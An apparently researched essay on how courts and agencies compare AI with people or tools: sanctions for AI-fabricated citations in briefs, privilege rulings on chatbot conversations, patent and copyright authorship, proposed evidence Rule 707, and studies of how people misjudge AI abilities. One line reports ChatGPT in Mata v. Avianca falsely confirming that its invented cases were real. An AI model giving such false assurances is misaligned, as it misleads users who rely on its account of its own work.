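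Penalties vary widely. In Withers v. City of Aberdeen, a dispute over legal fees in Mississippi, both sides filed briefs with invented citations. The judge removed all four lawyers from the case and barred two of them from her district for two years, as Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports. A California lawyer whose brief contained fictitious quotations paid $1,500.

In the California case, Del Biaggio v. Bansen, a lawyer used AI to add quotations to a brief during breaks in another trial. He asked his paralegal to verify them, but she thought he had already done so, and the brief went to the court unchecked. He called this a communication error. In July 2026 the California Court of Appeal held that his plan would have been inappropriate even if it had worked, according to extracts published by Reason. The State Bar's guidance says that "a lawyer" must review AI output, and the court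 added that lawyers have a basic duty to read the authorities they cite. It also thought he should have been suspicious when AI supplied quotations making exactly his point, because he had researched the same issue in the trial court and not found them.

In Delaware, a more knowledgeable lawyer made a similar mistake. His January 2026 brief contained fictitious citations and false statements of law. The day after his opponents pointed them out, he acknowledged using AI and attributed the failure to verify the citations to a paralegal's review. He also filed a corrected version that day, which removed the quotation marks but kept the false statements. Vice Chancellor Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, wrote that a lawyer cannot meet the duty of reasonable inquiry by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". She ranked AI below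 the paralegal, whereas the judges in *Ayinde* treated the lawyer's responsibility as the same whether the lawyer relied on a person or on AI.

Will ruled on the sanction on 13 November 2026. The lawyer was by then known to chair his firm's AI subcommittee and to be leading its trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that he had left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. Will fined him $2,500 and did not penalise the firm (Bureau of AI, *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*, 2026). His knowledge of AI did not stop him from making the mistake of handing the checking to junior staff, as busy lawyers often do.

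The Ninth Circuit explained the rule most fully in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026). At an immigration firm in California, law graduates who were not yet licensed wrote the legal arguments and found authorities for them. The firm's lawyers, Mike Sethi and William Rounds, admitted that they did not normally vet the citations. Their opening brief in one asylum case cited two judgments that did not exist and attributed invented or misplaced quotations to two real ones. The government's lawyers did not point out these errors in their reply.

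Sethi and Rounds said that the firm prohibited AI and required the graduates to check every citation. The court held that neither policy excused Sethi, who had signed the brief. The judges explained that lawyers break the rules when they sign and file a false citation, not when they research and draft, so it generally doesn't matter whether the citation came from a machine or a person. They applied California's version of Rule 5.3 to the firm's supervision of the graduates, not to the software. They suspended both lawyers from practising before the court for six months and imposed monetary sanctions. The penalties were severe mostly because the lawyers later blamed typing errors and Rounds repeatedly told the judges that nobody had used AI.

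In Gutierrez v. Lorenzo Food Group, the suspected AI errors turned out to be human. A brief filed in a federal court in New Jersey attributed quotations to the wrong cases. Judge Evelyn Padin spent months investigating, reviewed conflicting affidavits and held a hearing, and concluded that nobody had used generative AI. A lawyer had told a paralegal that the brief needed citations from the Third Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bind New Jersey's federal courts. The paralegal then attributed quotations from other courts to Third Circuit cases. The lawyer who signed the brief had reviewed only the first draft. Above the Law quotes Padin as saying that the use of AI was "not central" to her decision, because the lawyer had to make sure the brief was accurate whether or not anyone had used AI. She ordered him to pay a penalty and take courses on ethics and AI.

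Gutierrez supports the comparison on responsibility, since the same duty applied to the human error. But Padin learned how that error arose by questioning the people involved, and the firm could explain to the paralegal what she had misunderstood. A supervisor can't do the same with a chatbot. Questioning one is much less reliable, as the lawyers in Mata v. Avianca discovered in 2023 when ChatGPT's answers falsely confirmed that its invented cases were real.

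Across these cases, judges held AI-assisted work to a standard that many lawyers were not meeting for human work. That makes "treat it like a junior's work" risky advice. A lawyer who thinks supervising a junior means reading the draft for sense and trusting the citations will follow this advice by trusting the AI's citations too.

Courts have also begun to penalise poor supervision as a failing in itself. In April 2026 Magistrate Judge Peter Kang sanctioned a California lawyer mainly for failing to oversee a colleague who had filed fabricated citations. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) described the sanction as apparently rare. In his order, *Hill v. Workday* (2026), Kang attributed the fabrication partly to AI but ultimately to a lack of care and supervision. In Ayinde, Sharp and Johnson had told managing partners and heads of chambers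 to take practical measures against the misuse of AI, and said that courts would in future ask whether they had.

### What a check has to find

None of this shows a lawyer how to find the mistakes. In a patent case before the US District Court for the District of Kansas (2026), one lawyer received his colleagues' drafts on the day they were due. He read them in full and understood the arguments in general terms, but checked no citations because none caught his attention. Reading this way can work for a tired colleague's draft, where a garbled reference or an odd claim may stand out, but it works badly for citations invented by a language model, which look ordinary.

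The Ninth Circuit distinguished fabrications, which are cases or quotations that do not exist, from inaccuracies, where the case is real but does not support the claim. A lawyer can detect an invented case by looking it up, but has to read a real case closely to find an inaccuracy. The judges thought inaccuracies might do more damage in the long run because they are harder to notice. They cited research in which legal AI tools from the major publishers Westlaw and Lexis gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of a set of queries in 2024, but acknowledged that the rates may have fallen since.

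Solicitors Journal's *Beyond Ayinde* gives an example from competition law. An AI system finds a genuine leading judgment on exclusivity rebates, which are discounts for buying from only one supplier, and correctly describes the economic test in it, but presents the test as compulsory in every case, although courts have held in other judgments that it isn't. A lawyer who looks up and reads the leading judgment may still miss the mistake, because the qualification is in cases the system left out. To catch the omission, the lawyer has to do some independent research, which uses up part of the time the tool saved.

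The ABA's committee said more than the courts about how much checking is enough, advising in Opinion 512 that it depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large collection of contracts need not reread them all after testing the tool on a smaller set and finding those summaries accurate. The committee also thought that good past experience with a tool designed for legal work could justify a lighter review. Supervisors likewise check a reliable junior's work less closely, but the supplier of an AI tool may have changed the model since the lawyer tested it. The lawyer can therefore rely on the test only if it used the current version and documents similar to the contracts being summarised.

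The American judges do not let lawyers check only a sample of the citations in a court filing. The Ninth Circuit requires the lawyer who files a brief to read every authority in it, and the California and Delaware courts do not accept a paralegal's check as a substitute. This rule is easier to apply than the ABA's advice, and it does not depend on how good the tool is. Reading everything would be far too slow for many other uses of AI, such as sorting thousands of documents, where the lawyer still has to decide how large a sample to read.

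### Errors in judges' own chambers

Judges made the same mistakes in 2025. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix after a lawyer pointed out that it misstated the outcomes of cases and quoted passages that were not in the decisions it cited. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in schools. The original order named parties who were not in the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

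Both judges explained what had happened in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley, who had been asking about the errors, released in October 2025. In Neals's chambers, a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, against chambers and law school policy. In Wingate's chambers, a law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft the order from public information in the case file. Each judge said the draft had gone onto the public docket before the usual review.

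Judges often describe AI as an intern or a clerk, but here an actual intern and clerk were using it. The judge was supervising a person who might submit AI errors under their own name. A judge who trusted the clerk, perhaps after months of careful work, had no reason to read this draft differently from the last one. Sethi and Rounds were in the same position with their graduates, and banning AI didn't help because they still couldn't tell which drafts broke the ban.

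Both judges changed their procedures afterwards. Neals put his policy on AI into writing. Wingate had a second clerk review every draft and required staff to attach printed copies of the cases cited. The printed copies are probably the more useful safeguard against invented cases, since nobody can print a judgment that does not exist. They also work even if nobody knows or admits that a draft involved AI.

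The Administrative Office of the US Courts sent federal courts interim guidance on AI on 31 July 2025, days after the two judges withdrew their rulings. It allowed courts to use and experiment with AI but cautioned judges against delegating core judicial functions to it, including deciding cases. It told users to verify all AI output independently, and held both users and those who approve the use accountable for the work. It left individual courts to write their own policies.

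The UK Judiciary's guidance for England and Wales makes judges personally responsible for material produced in their name. It advises against using AI for research whose results the judge cannot verify independently. It also tells judges to discuss AI with any clerks or assistants who use it and make sure they use it appropriately, which covers the problem Neals and Wingate ran into.

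## Rulings that depend on whether AI is compared with a person or a tool

Some legal rules treat people and tools differently. Telling a secret to a friend can end its legal protection, while writing it in a notebook doesn't, and a painter, unlike a paintbrush, can own a copyright. When a court applies such a rule to an AI system, whether the judge compares the system with a person or a tool can help decide the case. The comparison doesn't affect a lawyer's duty to check a citation, which applies whether the citation came from a trainee, a search engine or a chatbot.

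On 10 February 2026, two federal judges ruled on whether people could keep their opponents from seeing what they had typed into chatbots while preparing for litigation. A judge in New York let prosecutors read a defendant's conversations and described the chatbot as a third party. A magistrate judge in Michigan protected a plaintiff's AI material and described chatbots as tools. The two cases also differed in several other ways.

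### A defendant's conversations with Claude

Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Once Heppner knew he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, to write reports outlining his possible defence. His lawyers had not asked him to do this. FBI agents seized about 31 of the documents when they searched his home, and his lawyers claimed two kinds of protection for them.

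Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work product doctrine covers material prepared for litigation, so that one side can't take the other side's preparation. Clients usually lose the privilege if they share the communication with an outsider. Work product protection is harder to lose, because it normally ends only when the material goes to an opponent or becomes likely to reach one.

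In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) rejected both claims. He held that the privilege claim failed simply because Claude is not an attorney. He cited an earlier ruling that a legal discussion between "two non-attorneys" is not privileged, which puts Claude in the position of a friend without a law degree. Some commentators had suggested comparing Claude with a cloud-based word processor instead. Rakoff replied that the privilege claim would fail under that comparison too, because using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged and all recognised privileges require "a trusting human relationship".

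Rakoff also found that the conversations were not confidential. Claude's users accepted a privacy policy under which Anthropic collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training and could disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff declined to treat Heppner's documents like the private notes a client makes before seeing a lawyer, which can be privileged, because Heppner had already shared "the equivalent of his notes with a third-party, Claude".

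The purpose of the conversations was harder to decide, because Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them. They had not directed him to use it, so Rakoff asked whether Heppner had wanted legal advice from Claude itself. Rakoff relied on Claude's disclaimers as evidence that he had not. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, the reply was that it was not a lawyer and could not formally do so. That is weak evidence of what Heppner wanted, because people often ask chatbots for advice even though it comes with a disclaimer.

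Rakoff also rejected the work product claim. In his view, the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, but Heppner had written the documents on his own initiative, and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy.

### The accountant as interpreter

Rakoff added that the privilege analysis might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude. In that case, he suggested, Claude could arguably be compared to "a highly trained professional" working as the lawyer's agent, and the privilege can cover such an agent's conversations with the client. The remark compares Claude with a human worker, but it did not affect the result.

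Louis Kovel was an accountant at a law firm that specialised in tax. When a grand jury investigated one of the firm's clients, Kovel refused to answer questions about what the client had told him, and a judge sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt. In 1961 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, set aside the conviction and sent the case back. Judge Henry Friendly reasoned that a client who speaks only a foreign language keeps attorney-client privilege when talking to a lawyer through an interpreter. He considered accounting a foreign language to many lawyers, so the privilege can also cover an accountant who helps a lawyer understand the client's affairs.

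Friendly limited this protection to clients who speak to the accountant in confidence to get the lawyer's advice. The privilege does not cover a client who wants only accounting services or the accountant's own advice. The Second Circuit applied that limit in 1995 in United States v. Adlman, which Rakoff cited alongside Kovel. A company's tax lawyer had consulted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about a corporate reorganisation, but the company could not show that the firm was helping the lawyer advise the company rather than giving its own tax advice.

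The Kovel doctrine therefore already relied on an analogy between an interpreter and an accountant before Rakoff suggested extending it to Claude. The analogy depends on the helper making the client's information usable by the lawyer. A client who, on a lawyer's instruction, uses Claude to turn five years of bank records into a timeline has a fairly good argument under Kovel. The argument is much weaker if the client asks Claude which defence to run, even at the lawyer's suggestion, because the advice would come from Claude.

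Confidentiality would remain a problem in both examples. An accountant who works for a law firm can promise to keep a client's secrets, and the firm can dismiss one who reveals them. The nearest equivalent for Claude is a contract that restricts what Anthropic does with the data. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* treats Rakoff's remark as an invitation to lawyers, but the privacy policy that counted against Heppner would presumably count against a client who used the same consumer account on a lawyer's instructions. Business versions of AI products often have stricter terms. According to Haynes Boone's *Texas Business Court Work Product Protection Can Extend*, written after a Texas ruling in June 2026, no court had yet decided whether such terms change the result.

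### "Tools, not persons"

The Michigan case was a civil employment dispute in which Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer, Gilbarco, and represented herself after her lawyers withdrew. The company asked the court to make her hand over everything about her use of AI in the lawsuit, and argued that she had given up any work product protection by using ChatGPT.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti (2026) refused to order Warner to produce the information the company requested. Lawyers often cite his order for the statement that ChatGPT and similar programs "are tools, not persons", even if people run them behind the scenes, but the order also rests on other grounds. Patti denied the request as late because the company filed it 18 days after the deadline for gathering evidence. In the alternative, he held that the federal civil rules protect what a party prepares for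 a lawsuit, that the information was irrelevant or at best not worth the burden of producing it, and that work product protection ends only with disclosure to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one. He also agreed with Warner that the company's theory would destroy the protection "in nearly every modern drafting environment".

The law firm Paul Weiss considers the "tool" description important to the outcome, but it also lists other differences between the two rulings that could explain the split.

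| | Heppner | Warner |
|---|---|---|
| Type of case | Criminal | Civil |
| Who used the AI | A defendant with lawyers, acting without their direction | A plaintiff representing herself |
| Protection decided | Privilege and work product | Work product |
| Whose preparation work product covers | The lawyer's | The party's |
| Privacy terms | The judge relied on Anthropic's policy | The judge did not discuss any policy |
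| Comparison | A non-lawyer and a third party | A tool |

On work product, Rakoff and Patti would probably each have reached the same result with the other's comparison. If Heppner had written his reports on a legal pad, which is a tool, Rakoff would still have denied protection because no lawyer had asked for them. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* makes the same point, that such documents fail the test whether the client produces them by hand or with AI. If Warner had discussed her case with a well-read friend, who is a person but not her adversary, she would have kept her protection under the rule Patti applied unless the friend was likely to tell the company.

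The comparison could have mattered more to Heppner's claim of privilege. If Claude were like a notebook, his reports would look much more like private notes for a lawyer, and Rakoff could not have said that Heppner had shared them with Claude. Rakoff could still have relied on the privacy policy, because it covers what Anthropic may do with the text, and Anthropic is a third party whether Claude is compared with a person or a tool.

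Nelson Mullins' *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* criticises both approaches. It objects that calling a chatbot a tool overlooks how it differs from a word processor, since users' inputs go to a company's servers, where the company can store and reuse them. It also finds Heppner too broad, citing a Harvard Law Review commentary that courts don't ask whether a client who contacts a lawyer through Gmail has lost the privilege. Both objections lead to the question of who can obtain the text and on what terms. A judge can answer that from the contract and the product's settings without deciding whether Claude is more like a person or a tool.

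### Later rulings on AI conversations

By mid-2026 courts had issued at least eight opinions on these questions in about four months, according to Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*. All came from trial-level judges, and none had gone through an appeal. Most of the civil rulings protected the AI user, though for different reasons.

Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, gave the most detailed reasons. Archie Morgan was suing his former employer in Colorado without a lawyer, and the company wanted to know which AI tool he was using. The judge held that work product protection can cover a self-represented person's use of AI. She distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case in which the defendant had acted apart from his lawyer, whereas Morgan was both party and advocate. But the distinction between civil and criminal cases explains only part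 of the disagreement, because Rakoff had also rejected the reasoning of *Shih v. Petal Card*, a civil case in which a judge protected material prepared without a lawyer's direction.

Dominguez Braswell compared chatbots with email. She pointed out that Google can access millions of messages, but nobody thinks that everyone with a Gmail account has given up all privacy. She argued that people may have a stronger claim to privacy with chatbots than with email, because many chatbots "simulate empathy, foster trust" and draw out sensitive information. Rakoff had denied privilege because no trusting human relationship can exist between a user and Claude, whereas Dominguez Braswell counted the appearance of such a relationship in the user's favour. The judges were deciding different legal questions, so their rulings do not directly contradict each other, but they show that a chatbot's resemblance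 to a person doesn't favour the same side in every dispute.

Morgan won only in part. He had to name any AI tool he had used with the company's confidential information, because he hadn't shown that the name would reveal his strategy. The judge also barred both sides from putting confidential information into an AI tool unless the provider's contract forbids the provider to train on it or disclose it, and lets the user have it deleted. She acknowledged that this rule excludes most free and cheap products and may disadvantage people who can't afford better ones.

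The Texas ruling is the closest match to Heppner because both involved a client who had lawyers but consulted a chatbot himself. Kris Tate, the principal of a car business, used ChatGPT to think through a commercial dispute. On 3 June 2026, in Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital, Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court read the conversations privately and let the company withhold most of them. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that he expressly disagreed with Heppner and held that the Texas rules set a different standard. Those rules define work product as material prepared "by or for a party", which includes material a client prepares.

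*What the Feds Took, Texas May Protect* (Schwegmann and Barnes, 2026) separates two questions that people tend to merge when they call AI a "tool". A court must first decide whether the material is work product, and then whether sharing it with an AI company ended the protection. Heppner lost on the first question, and Tate won on both. The federal civil rule has almost the same wording as the Texas rule, so Schwegmann and Barnes attribute the different results to how the judges read their rules. Tate still had to identify the tool and every document from the other side that he had given it. Dorfman's ruling didn't address attorney-client privilege, and it was a preliminary entry that either side could ask him to reconsider.

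Other judges have based their rulings on who was using the AI and for what. In Assini v. Hayward, a court quashed a subpoena to OpenAI for a self-represented defendant's ChatGPT records. In Jones v. Delta Air Lines, by contrast, a self-represented plaintiff kept ChatGPT open while the airline's lawyers questioned her under oath, and claimed attorney-client privilege when they asked whether she was feeding it their questions. According to Baker Donelson, the court stopped this and reminded her that privilege requires an attorney.

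Expert witnesses get less protection, because the other side is entitled to examine their methods. In Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil, the court ordered the release of prompts an expert had used to narrow down a large set of documents. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), a district judge held that prompts an expert's team uses to choose her documents are part of the basis for her opinions. Nobody in that case had kept a complete record of the prompts. An expert can later ask a human assistant how they picked out the relevant files, but with a chatbot the prompts may be the only reliable record of the instructions, so losing them does more damage.

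In the Kansas case Airbnb v. Tillman, a court order required each side to certify certain safeguards in writing before submitting the other's confidential files to an AI tool. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes how Alan Tillman, who represented himself, gave Codex, an OpenAI agent linked to his ChatGPT account, access to a folder on his own computer that contained Airbnb's files. Tillman argued that he had uploaded nothing. On 2 December 2026, Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland held that giving Codex access to the files counted as submitting them.

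Tillman's argument would be natural for ordinary desktop software, which can open a file without sending it off the computer. Someone who compared Codex with an assistant would have seen the problem sooner, because an assistant let into a filing room plainly has access to the files. But the assistant comparison leaves out the company that runs the model. Tillman admitted that he could not certify what happened in the provider's storage and backup systems. Wieland barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and made him pay Airbnb's reasonable costs of arguing the sanctions motion, but refused to ban AI from the whole case.

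### Inventors and laboratory equipment

Patent law also requires a choice between treating an AI system as a person or as a tool, because a patent application must name the inventor. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler named his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor on two applications. In 2022, in Thaler v. Vidal, a federal appeals court held that only a human being can be an inventor under US law. The court did not decide how much a person must contribute when an AI system does part of the work.

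In February 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office applied a test for human collaborators to decide whether a person who used AI could be named as an inventor. Courts use this test, called the Pannu factors after a 1998 case, to identify joint inventors. The person must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or putting it into practice. The contribution must not be insignificant in quality compared with the whole invention, and it must go beyond explaining what was already known. The office assessed the person's contribution as it would in a human team, though it never said that an AI system could be a joint inventor. Someone who designed a prompt to draw out a particular solution might qualify, but someone who merely gave an AI system a problem might not.

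On 28 November 2025 the office withdrew that guidance. It now describes AI systems as tools "analogous to laboratory equipment", software or research databases. Examiners use the Pannu factors only when two or more humans worked on the invention. For a person working alone with AI, they ask whether the person formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention, which is the traditional test of conception.

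The new comparison with equipment is simpler, and it spares a person who works alone from a test designed for teams, but it may not make the hard cases easier. Suppose a chemist asks a model for a molecule that blocks an enzyme, and the model outputs a structure nobody had thought of. A microscope can show a chemist something unexpected, but it doesn't propose a molecule. If the model counts as equipment, it can't be a rival inventor, but the chemist must still have conceived the molecule. That could be harder to show than the significant contribution the 2024 guidance required. The 2025 guidance is the office's current approach, though it doesn't bind the courts, which will have to decide what conception means when the complete idea first appears in a model's output.

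### The commissioned artist and the machine employee

In registration guidance issued in March 2023, the US Copyright Office compared AI with a person, likening prompts to "instructions to a commissioned artist". The user specifies what the picture should show, and the machine determines how to show it. A customer who asks a painter for a sunset over a harbour is not the author of the painting, because copyright protects expression, not ideas. The painter is the author. When an AI system makes the picture, no human is in the painter's position, so nobody owns a copyright in the part the machine produced.

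Comparing an AI system with an artist treats the system more like a person and leaves its user with less copyright protection. Comparing it with a camera would favor the user. In 1884 the Supreme Court held that a photographer was the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde because he had arranged the pose, costume and lighting. The Copyright Office prefers the comparison with an artist mainly because of how little control users have. In a January 2025 report, it concluded that prompts alone do not give users of the available systems enough control over the result, partly because the same prompt can produce very different images. Users can still own the copyright in what they add themselves, such as their own drawing that remains visible in the output, or a creative selection and arrangement of images.

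The office had already applied this view to Jason Allen, whose AI-generated picture won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. Allen said he had used at least 624 prompts. In 2023 the office refused to register the picture unless he gave up any claim to the parts that the AI system had generated, and he sued in 2024. The number of prompts does not settle whether Allen was more like a client who sends a painting back 624 times, and so has not painted it, or a photographer who takes 624 shots and owns them all. The answer depends on how far his choices determined the details of the picture, which is a question about the software and how he used it.

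When Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, he named his "Creativity Machine" as the author and claimed ownership as if he were its employer. Under the work-made-for-hire rule, an employer counts as the author of what employees create as part of their jobs. Thaler argued that a company can therefore be an author without being human, and that he should own the machine's output in the same way.

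The federal appeals court in Washington rejected this argument in Thaler v. Perlmutter in March 2025. The judges held that the Copyright Act requires a human to create the work in the first place. They pointed to provisions that make little sense for a machine, such as those that base a copyright's length on the author's lifetime or pass rights to the author's surviving family. The work-made-for-hire rule says the employer is "considered" the author. The court read this as giving the employer the legal benefits of authorship without removing the need for a human creator.

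In structure-mapping terms, Thaler carried over the relation between employer and product but left out the human employee that the relation depends on. He also argued that he was the author himself because he had built and used the machine. That argument treats the machine as a tool and might have been stronger, but the court refused to consider it because he had not relied on it before the Copyright Office. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026, so the ruling stands. It does not settle how much human involvement is enough when an applicant claims to have used AI as a tool.

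### Machine output as expert testimony

The proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply a test for human experts to machines without deciding whether a machine resembles a person. The test comes from Rule 702, which covers expert witnesses in federal courts. The side calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts, the methods are reliable, and the expert applied them reliably to the case.

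A party might avoid the Rule 702 test by offering an AI system's output without an expert. Suppose an investor feeds trading records into an AI system and offers the court its conclusion that a false announcement caused a share price to fall. An economist's testimony to the same effect would have to satisfy Rule 702. The AI system isn't a witness, so the other side can't cross-examine it, and the hearsay rules cover only statements by people. Under the proposed rule, the judge could admit the output only if it met the requirements that would apply to the economist. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

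A jury can't easily judge a specialised conclusion for itself, whether it comes from an expert or a machine, so a judge checks the reasoning behind it first. The proposal doesn't require the machine to have qualifications, a career or a reason to tell the truth. The comparison is still awkward in places. An economist can explain why the announcement and not a rise in interest rates caused the fall, while an AI system's explanation of its own answer may not describe how it produced the answer. The investor would probably need evidence of how the system performs on similar records, and that evidence would have to cover the version that produced the output.

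Only the Justice Department's representative opposed the proposal when the judiciary's advisory committee on evidence voted in May 2025 to seek public comment on it. Critics worry that a rule for machine evidence offered without an expert could encourage parties to stop using experts, although the committee said it did not intend this. Public comment closed on 16 February 2026. The proposal still needs approval from the judiciary's rule-making bodies and the Supreme Court, and Congress then has time to block it, so it could not take effect before 1 December 2027.

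## Predicting AI errors from how a person would perform

Few officials have test results for similar work when they decide which tasks to give an AI system. They have usually seen a handful of its answers, so they draw on what they know about people and judge the system as they would a new colleague who gave the same answers.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, use the name "ability model" for the way people judge one another's work. Each person has a level of ability in a field and each task has a level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Testing bodies use the same idea, under the name item response theory, to score standardised exams. A common version is

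$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-d)}}$$

where $P$ is the chance of success, $a$ is the person's ability and $d$ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. A clerk with an ability of 2 therefore solves half of the problems with a difficulty of 2, but 98% of those with a difficulty of −2. A supervisor who sees this clerk succeed at hard problems has good reason to stop worrying about the easy ones.

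Failures are informative too, and failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. Suppose the supervisor doesn't know whether a new clerk has an ability of 2 or 0. A clerk with an ability of 0 is between six and seven times as likely as one with an ability of 2 to fail an easy problem, but less than twice as likely to fail a hard one. A mistake on a simple form can therefore damage a clerk's reputation more than a wrong answer on a difficult point of law.

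This works for people because they mostly agree on which tasks are hard. Human projection is the further assumption that an AI system finds easy or hard what people find easy or hard. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that someone imagines a task has for an AI system as

$$\tilde{d}_{AI} = \lambda d_{human} + (1-\lambda)d_{AI}$$

where $\lambda$ runs from 0, for someone who judges by the system's real difficulties, to 1, for someone who uses only human ones.

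### Maths problems that ChatGPT failed at random

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international maths test for schools, covering fourth grade to the end of high school. They gave the problems to adults online and measured each problem's difficulty by the share who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave the same problems to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

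ChatGPT got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for the average person. But it failed about a fifth of the problems no matter how hard people found them, including the ones that almost everybody solved.

Dreyfuss and Raux then asked 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and another 222 to do the same for a randomly chosen person. The instructions didn't mention difficulty, and neither group knew about the other. The first group gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, while the second gave a random person about 85% and 30%. The first group overrated ChatGPT on easy problems and underrated it on hard ones.

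Expectations of ChatGPT fell only half as steeply as expectations of a person, which could mean that people projected only in part. Dreyfuss and Raux's alternative explanation is that participants seem to have treated ChatGPT much as they would a person who is very good at maths. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, the two slopes were almost the same.

Each participant also saw one result, either a success or a failure, and then revised an estimate for a different problem. Success on a hard problem raised expectations of ChatGPT more than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy problem lowered them more than failure on a hard one. This reasoning is sound when judging a person, but for this version of ChatGPT, failure on an easy problem was no more informative about its performance on other problems than failure on a hard one.

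### Deciding which work to hand over

In a second experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether projection leads people to give an AI system the wrong work. They made up one set of easy problems, on which people scored 78%, and one set of hard problems, on which people scored 23%. The AI system scored 66% on both. With equal numbers of each, there are four ways to assign the work:

| Who does the work | Easy problems | Hard problems | Overall |
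|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 78% | 23% | 50.5% |
| AI does everything | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| AI does the easy problems, people the hard ones | 66% | 23% | 44.5% |
| People do the easy problems, AI the hard ones | 78% | 66% | 72% |

The last plan is the best, but a manager who projects fully will never settle on it. If human ability is set to 0 in the formula above, the human scores put the easy problems at a difficulty of about −1.27 and the hard ones at 1.21. A manager who has watched the AI system score 66% on hard problems will infer an ability of 1.87, which implies 96% on easy problems. The manager will then give the system the easy problems too, but it will score only 66% on them. A manager who has watched the system only on easy problems, where it also scores 66%, will infer an ability of −0.60, which implies just 14% on hard problems, and so will never try it on the work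 where it would help most.

Participants made 60 practice decisions, each time giving a problem to a person or to the AI system and seeing whether the choice succeeded. They then chose which of the two would do a final batch of each type of problem. For half of the participants, the AI was "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing. For the others, it was an unnamed "black box". With Morgan, 34% gave all the work to the AI, compared with 15% with the black box. With Morgan, 55% divided the work correctly, compared with 73% with the black box.

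These groups had only 59 and 58 people. In an earlier, larger sample, complete handover was also less common with the black box, but correct decisions were no more common. Dreyfuss and Raux thought that many of those participants had misjudged which set was harder for people, so in the second sample they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school". The black box also made people expect less of the AI system in general, which explains only part of the effect. Even with Morgan, more than half of the participants found the best division of work after enough practice. An office that keeps separate scores for easy and hard work can probably find it too.

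This doesn't contradict Hou and colleagues' result on wording, because the Morgan experiment changed more than the words and measured a decision about work instead of an opinion. The Morgan result is more relevant to procurement officials who try out products with names and friendly manners.

### Generalising from one answer to another

People generalise from only some of the answers they see. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements covering 79 kinds of task, from law and medicine to logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, people left their estimate unchanged. A correct answer about a television comedy, for example, doesn't suggest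 skill at arithmetic. The revisions people did make were regular enough for software to predict.

Vafa and colleagues used that software to stand in for human users and compared its predictions with the actual answers of eight language models. Some of the unexpected answers would be hard to imagine from a person. Meta's Llama 2 correctly tracked which football players had swapped positions in one puzzle but failed to do so in an almost identical one. It also worked out an economic quantity correctly and then got a basic sum wrong.

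They also argue that a better model can give worse results in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a user learns this and gives it nothing else. A second model can also do advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. The user sees it get advanced calculus right, assumes it can do the rest of mathematics too, and gets wrong answers to elementary calculus questions. The second model can answer every question the first can, but a larger share of the answers it gives are wrong.

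The evidence that this happens is weaker than the argument for it. When wrong and missed answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best of the eight models. When users would rely on an answer only if they were 99% sure of it, GPT-4 came last. But the gap between its score (0.379) and the best (0.392) was very small, and the expectations came from software imitating people.

People expect an AI system's performance to vary less from topic to topic than a person's. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths, and estimated how a partner had done on the same questions. The partner was either a person or an AI system, and the researchers chose human and AI partners with similar scores in each topic. Participants still expected the AI system's scores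 in the four topics to rise and fall together much more than a person's.

In the same experiment, people projected their own performance less onto the AI system than onto another person. A statistical model in which people started from their own ability and their own sense of what was difficult best explained how they judged another person, but not how they judged the AI system. Before seeing any results, they expected the AI system to beat them by three questions out of 12, and another person to beat them by less than one. So officials may be picturing a generally clever person rather than simply themselves, and such a person should have no trouble copying a case number.

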